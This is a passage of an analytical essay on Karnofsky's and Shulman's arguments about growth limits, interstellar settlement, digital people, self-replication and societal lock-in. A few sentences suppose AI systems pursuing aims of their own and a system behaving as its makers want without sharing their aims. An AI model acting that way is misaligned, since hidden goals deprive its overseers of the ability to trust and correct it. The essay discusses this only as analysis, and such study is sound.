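Karnofsky concludes from this that growth could fade, speed up until it hits a limit, or end in collapse. He doesn't think fading is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the long run. David Roodman, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to that history, and the curve reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean that growth would be as fast as possible until something stops it, though he notes that the choice of curve is disputed.

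Some readers objected that an economy can grow without using more matter. A better song or medicine may need no more atoms than a worse one, so people might keep creating value forever out of the same materials. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that this is conceivable and works out what it would require. He imagines that every atom in the galaxy is a person, and that each second of the year is worth as much to each of them as everything the world now produces in a year. An economy growing 2% a year would pass that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better.

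Karnofsky says he never meant this as a mathematical proof. He asks why a trend only a couple of centuries old should last another 10,000 years. That is a good answer to anyone who expects steady growth forever. The objection still matters over shorter periods, because an economy could become many times more valuable before its energy use reached any of the limits above. It is weaker against Shulman, because he counts watts, robots and computers directly.

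### What the speed of light changes

Karnofsky uses the speed of light to rule out leaving the galaxy within 8,200 years. But his limits of 250 and 20 years count every atom in the galaxy, and nobody could reach most of them in that time. Even at the speed of light, ships could reach about a hundred stars at most in 20 years, and perhaps 150,000 of the galaxy's 250 billion in 250 years. This strengthens his point that fast growth can't last, because growth would hit its limits much sooner than he calculated.

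It also changes the kind of growth that is possible. Settlers who leave the Sun in all directions can be no more than t light years away after t years. The space within their reach is a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of time:

V = (4/3)πt³

The volume therefore grows by a fraction 3/t each year. A hundred years after departure, that is at most 3% a year. After 150 years it falls below 2%, which is slower than the world economy grows today, and after 1,000 years it is 0.3%. Real expansion would be slower because ships travel below the speed of light, settlers need time to build at each star, and the galaxy is a fairly thin disc.

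The industrial explosion could in principle fill the solar system within decades, but growth would have to slow as it spread to other stars, because even the nearest is more than four light years away. If an economy doubled every month and used up the Sun's output in under four years, its first ship to another star would take longer than that to arrive. Crossing the galaxy at close to the speed of light would take roughly 100,000 years.

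### War between stars

Shulman thinks a short lead could be decisive within the solar system. He told 80,000 Hours that a country a year ahead might have robots on the Moon and all the asteroids before its rivals caught up. The rivals would lack the industry to remove those robots, even once they had the same technology. No state owns these places, and he doubts that the existing space treaty would necessarily stop such a land grab.

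He is much less sure about war between stars, which he discussed with Patel in 2023. Distance helps the defender, because an attacker needs enormous energy to send even a small force at high speed, while the defender can use everything already at the star. Dust is also dangerous at such speeds. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a grain weighing just over a billionth of a gram hits a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light with the energy of a grenade.

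But an attack may be worthwhile even if it wastes a lot of energy. A star releases its energy over billions of years, and Shulman knows of no easy way to release it faster. If an attacker used a thousand years of one star's output to capture another star for a billion years, it would gain a million times the energy it used. Defenders might prevent this gain by using up their resources first, for instance by feeding stars into black holes and using the energy to fight. Whether they could do so depends on technology nobody has, and Shulman told Patel, "I'm not going to say I know the answer."

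### Would more settlements make civilisation safer?

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a post much discussed among people who study extinction risks, argues that spreading to other stars would increase those risks. People often defend space settlement as insurance, since a disaster on one planet would leave the others alive, but some disasters might spread across the whole galaxy. The post's examples include hostile self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would destroy everything in its path at nearly the speed of light. Each independent settlement would be another place where someone could start such a disaster, by accident or on purpose. Preventing this would take a system of government that reached every settlement and almost never failed.

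If such a disaster is possible, even a small risk per settlement adds up quickly. Suppose 100,000 settlements each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting one. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% in the first century and 63% over a thousand years. However, extra settlements can't make a disaster possible if physics forbids it. If there is a 10% chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay, the risk from it stays at or below 10% however many stars people settle.

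One commenter on the post similarly argues that a civilisation with one Dyson swarm could be wiped out only if it were deeply mistaken about physics. On this view, the danger is a remote possibility, not the probable outcome suggested by the post's title. That seems right about vacuum decay but too confident about self-replicating weapons, which need no new physics. How dangerous those weapons would be depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which Shulman leaves open.

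Another commenter replies that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light would put some settlements beyond the reach of any disaster. A lasting escape also depends on the expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies apart until nothing can cross between them. Without that expansion, if vacuum decay began a thousand years after a probe left at 99% of the speed of light, and spread at the speed of light, it would catch the probe 99,000 years later.

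## Karnofsky's case: digital people, space settlement and lock-in

In Karnofsky's view, population growth could give a civilisation able to spread this far a reason to do it. He thinks future technology could produce digital people, his term for detailed computer simulations of people living in virtual environments. If they could copy themselves as easily as people copy software, their numbers might grow until they needed energy and metal from beyond the Earth, and eventually from beyond the solar system.

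### What happens when people can copy themselves

Karnofsky introduces the economics in *The Duplicator* (2021), whose title refers to a machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two. He argues that for most of history, people had ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output supported more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth levelled off at about its present rate. A duplicator would restore the loop, because extra output could pay for more copies, and each copy would start work at once with all the original's skills.

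In Karnofsky's worked example, 100 people each produce one unit of output a year. Making one more copy of a person takes ten units. The 100 people have five ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5%. At first, output takes more than four years to double. If the number of ideas grows in proportion to the population, output more than doubles every year from year 15, and by year 19 it is over 100,000 times its starting level. The example doesn't account for the possibility that ideas get harder to find. Karnofsky notes that progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than that difficulty does.

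Karnofsky concludes that an economy of copied people could double every year or even every month until it ran out of some physical resource. He assumes that growth returns to the acceleration in Roodman's disputed curve and doesn't calculate how fast anyone could build the machines, so his conclusion supports Shulman's estimate less than it seems to.

Digital people could have a larger effect than the duplicator. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, published on his blog Cold Takes in July 2021, Karnofsky imagines them running thousands or even millions of times faster than a biological brain. A digital person could make hundreds of copies of themselves to try different approaches to a problem, then make many more copies of whichever did best. A copy made for a single task could afterwards retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money.

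Digital people would have no bodies, but Karnofsky considers this a minor problem because they could design robots to do the mining and manufacturing. His scenario therefore depends on robots, as Shulman's does, and however fast digital people think, they would still have to wait for power stations and steelworks to be built.

Nobody yet knows how to make a digital person. The most obvious route is to scan a human brain and simulate it, but Karnofsky writes in *Digital People FAQ* that neuroscientists seem nowhere near understanding brains well enough. He thinks digital people could arrive within decades because PASTA might do the necessary research. The cost is also uncertain. He cites a best guess that a computer matching a human brain would have cost about $100,000 in 2021, and a high estimate of about $1 trillion. At the higher price, the digital population could not explode until computers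 became vastly cheaper.

### From crowded computers to other stars

Karnofsky thinks that if the population exploded, it "might reach the point" where digital people had to leave the solar system to find material and energy for more computers. Moving would be much easier for them than for biological humans, who need air, food and protection from radiation. Digital people could live anywhere computers can run, and the galaxy has plenty of energy, raw materials and room. They would still need robots that could build solar panels and computer factories at the destination.

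Digital people's motive for multiplying is also less certain than the arithmetic. Someone who could copy themselves might not want a billion copies, and a few greatly improved minds might do the work better than a huge population of ordinary ones. Those few might still want a lot of energy, but the demand would come from whatever they wanted to compute rather than from population pressure.

### If AI systems fill the role

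Karnofsky uses digital people as his example partly because they are easy to picture. In the essay's introduction, he says any technology that could duplicate human minds and give extreme control over their experiences and surroundings would have similar consequences. One reader of the FAQ objected that purely artificial minds, with no need for human pleasures, would take over the galaxy more efficiently than simulated people. Another participant replied that advanced AI probably could spread by itself, but that if it stayed under human control, digital people might still be important for working out what humanity values, negotiating with one another and supervising the AI.

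If AI systems take the place of digital people, expansion requires one less invention, since nobody has to simulate a brain. Digital people might multiply because they wanted children or more copies of themselves, whereas AI systems might multiply because their owners told them to, or because they had aims of their own that took a lot of energy and matter.

The moral stakes would depend on whether the settlers were conscious. Karnofsky believes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. He imagines replacing his neurons one at a time with electronic parts that behave exactly the same way. Nothing he said or did would change, so he could never remark that his experience was fading, and he concludes that it would not fade. He also considers that he may be wrong, in which case the settlers could still decide how the galaxy was run, including for any biological humans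 living in it, but how their own lives went would not matter in itself.

### Would one replicator use everything?

Shulman made a similar argument about AI in 2023, when Patel asked him whether a Malthusian future, in which population grows until it runs short of something it needs, was inevitable. Birth rates are falling now, but Shulman expects AI to reverse that trend, because an AI could quickly earn back what it cost to create, so anyone who wanted more AIs could pay for them. Even if most people and most AIs did not want to multiply, the copies of a single one that did could keep multiplying until they had used every resource available to them.

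How many resources a population of copies can use depends on property rights. Suppose a thousand owners hold equal shares of the solar system, and one of them fills its share with copies. If property rights hold, that owner has an enormous population but uses only a thousandth of the resources. Suppose instead that resources belong to whoever reaches them first. If that owner's population starts level with each of the others and keeps doubling while theirs stay the same, it matches all of them combined after ten doublings and outnumbers them a thousand to one after 20.

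Shulman told Patel that a society could avoid, or at least contain, the Malthusian outcome in several ways. People could agree on norms that blocked maximum reproduction. The law could require anyone who created a mind to give it a minimum amount of wealth. Separate jurisdictions could also make different choices, with some having many inhabitants with few resources each and others having fewer inhabitants with more.

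He also described a generous policy that would bring the limit closer. If a government taxed natural resources and paid every mind an equal income, those who wanted copies would keep making them until the payment barely covered the cost of running one more. A fund that gave 10 billion minds a thousand times what each needed to survive would end up supporting 10 trillion at subsistence level.

The argument gives good reason to expect heavy use of some resources, as long as at least one replicator owns some and nobody stops it. It doesn't show that most resources will be used heavily. That would require either that most owners want more minds, more computing or something else that takes energy and matter, or that large resources are unclaimed and open to anyone who can reach them. Unclaimed resources are easier to find in space than on Earth, because nobody owns the asteroids or other stars.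 A ban on settling them would have to hold everywhere, since one group that broke it could claim a great deal. But if a treaty divided up space before anyone left, the outcome would again depend on what most owners wanted, as in the case of the thousand owners.

### How a society could become permanent

Population growth might explain why people settle the galaxy. Karnofsky is also concerned that their settlements could undergo lock-in, meaning that key features of a society, such as who rules it, become fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years.

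In his example, a community of digital people forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals the laws that protect basic rights. Its leader then makes it impossible for power to change hands, either by gaining access to the program that runs everyone's virtual world or by using robots to alter the server physically. Whenever a change of power is about to happen, the program blocks it or resets the world to an earlier state. Someone outside could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of space settlement, it might be light-years from anyone interested in doing so.

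In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky argues that technology could remove most of the obstacles that stopped past emperors and dictators who wanted to rule forever. Digital rulers need not age, so power would not have to shift when a ruler died. A population that never died and already filled its territory might hardly change, without new generations to bring new values. Past governments could never watch everybody, but whoever controlled a server could monitor everyone on it and staff the police with copies of themselves. Advanced technology could also protect a society from most droughts, shortages and other natural shocks.

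Karnofsky adds that many governments now welcome change because they hope to make life better, and they might lose interest in it once little remained to improve. Shulman expects technological progress to run out as a source of change, though he thinks fashion might keep changing. He told Patel that doublings in four months, then two, then one would run out very quickly. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, even an endless series would be over in eight months, so growth would have to hit physical limits before then.

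A permanent society would also have to keep its software intact. Karnofsky relies on digital error correction, which stores several copies of anything important and restores any copy that differs from the others. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and the version held by the majority is kept. With three copies, the chance of losing the original in a year is about 1 in 3,400. With 11 copies, it is about 1 in 2 billion. These figures assume that errors are independent. Extra copies don't protect against a flaw that all of them share, or against a ruler who orders the same change to every copy.

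Karnofsky had little technical work to draw on when he wrote about lock-in. He cited informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel and called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later made the technical case in *AGI and lock-in* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it feasible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values. Institutions built from AGI could then, they argue, pursue those values competently with high probability for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

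Their version doesn't depend on digital people, so it avoids one of the most speculative steps in Karnofsky's. They claim only that it would be technologically possible, and leave open whether anyone will have both the power and the wish to do it. Two of the three authors are Shulman and the physicist whose notes Karnofsky had used, so their work isn't an independent check on his.

### Would rivals keep things changing?

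Karnofsky says technology seems less likely to remove one source of change, competition between societies. A government with complete control over its own people could still face an attack from outside. The economist Robin Hanson pressed this objection in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, published on the same day as Karnofsky's essay in July 2021. Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a world of simulated brains, had inspired much of the essay.

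Hanson also doubted that digital technology would give rulers much more control at home. He argued that governments fall when enough of the local military power coordinates a rebellion, and that totalitarian states already try to prevent this with spies and control of the news. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that rulers who could read the surface of people's minds would learn little more than if they heard everything people said. Rebels could speak indirectly, and some of the enforcers would be lazy, corrupt or rebellious themselves. He was more worried about world government, which would be easier to set up if most simulated people lived in one or a few large cities.

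Shulman's remarks to Patel weaken the point about unreliable enforcers. Past regimes had to recruit soldiers and police from the population and keep them loyal. If people could set an AI's motives as easily as they could change its behaviour in 2023, a ruler could build a security force that was always loyal. This would take better control over AI motives than anyone had then, because a system can behave as its makers want without sharing their aims.

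Karnofsky replies that competition might or might not continue. Whoever developed PASTA first, even by a few months, could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and unite the world under one power. The major powers could instead sign a treaty to divide the galaxy and stay out of each other's territory. Or settlements might be so easy to defend that nobody attacked them.

These possibilities closely match the list in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* by Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI. Assadi examines futures that competition brings about even though almost nobody would have chosen them, as he thinks happened with the rise of agriculture. He concludes that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle stop this competitive pressure, and he finds it hard to see what else could. This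 suggests that Karnofsky has identified the right conditions, though Karnofsky doesn't claim to know whether any of them will hold.

Karnofsky thinks the outcome could be predictable even if competition continued. The most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings might fill most of the galaxy and do little except compete for resources. He thinks Hanson envisions a similar future, with a population so large that nearly everyone has to work constantly to survive. Karnofsky therefore sees three broad futures: deliberate lock-in, competition with a predictable winner, and a society that stays open to real change. He argues that if this century determines which we get, it could be the most important century of all, even if the result is the open society.

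That conclusion assumes that this century will settle the matter. If an open society could still collapse into lock-in 10,000 years later, the decisive moment might come then. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in and considers it one of the less developed parts of his series. He also thinks most of his case for taking this century seriously would hold without the lock-in argument.

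### States that a society can't leave

Shulman argued to Patel that if a society keeps changing and can reach a state it can't leave, it will eventually end up there unless it finds a way to rule that state out. Extinction is one such state, and another is a dictatorship that programs AI police to keep copies of the dictator in power forever.

He gives the example of a democracy in which one election cycle in 50 produces a dictatorship of this kind. The chance of getting through n elections, each with a risk p, is

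(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2% and an election every four years, the democracy has about a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to cut the risk at each election to about 1 in 360 million. Fast minds would reach these dangers sooner in calendar time. People running a thousand times faster than humans would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year, and people running a million times faster would do so in about nine hours.

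Karnofsky notices the same asymmetry. Societies that reject lock-in keep getting new chances to adopt it, while a few years under a government that wants it could make it permanent.

But disaster is certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If a society started with a 2% risk and halved it at every election, the total risk over its entire future would be less than 4%. Shulman thinks faster change might even motivate people to reduce the risk, because they tend to neglect a war that might come in 50 years but would have a strong reason to prevent one that might come this year. A society that succeeded would have locked in at least one feature, its protection against permanent dictatorship. Karnofsky allows for such benign uses of lock-in, including lasting protection for human rights, although he considers lock-in scary by default.

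### How much delay is worth it?

Like Shulman, Karnofsky is reluctant to see the fastest possible growth. He warns that hasty lock-in, or spreading through the galaxy too quickly, could create a huge world of conscious digital people that is "heavily dysfunctional, dystopian or at least falling short of its potential". He thinks digital people could build a much better society than today's, without disease or material poverty, given acceptable starting conditions and a great deal of patience.

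In a later Cold Takes post, *How To Make The Best Of The Most Important Century?*, he explains how a race could lead to the bad outcome. Once groups can copy themselves without limit and expand through space, each may feel intense pressure to move as fast as it can. The less careful groups could then outnumber the careful ones and determine what the galaxy becomes. Countries that feared permanent rule by a rival might also attack early to prevent it.

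Karnofsky would rather see governments negotiate first. They might give each country or person the right to create a certain number of digital people within a certain region of space. He thinks it would be even better to delay every irreversible step while people work out together what they want, a period the philosopher Toby Ord calls the "Long Reflection". Supporters have suggested that it could last from a few centuries to perhaps a million years. Hanson rejected the idea outright in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). One problem with a very long delay is that any authority able to prevent space settlement for thousands of years would already have much of the power that a permanent dictatorship needs.

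Shulman's suggestion is far more modest. He told Patel that the transition could take a few years instead of a few months, and that "losing a year or two seems worth it" if people managed things better as a result. For a civilisation that might last a billion years, two years is two parts in a billion. The delay would matter much more to people now alive, since roughly 120 million of them die every two years and faster medical progress might save some of them. Shulman worries that dangerous technologies that might otherwise have arrived over several centuries, such as new biological weapons, would all arrive at nearly the same time.
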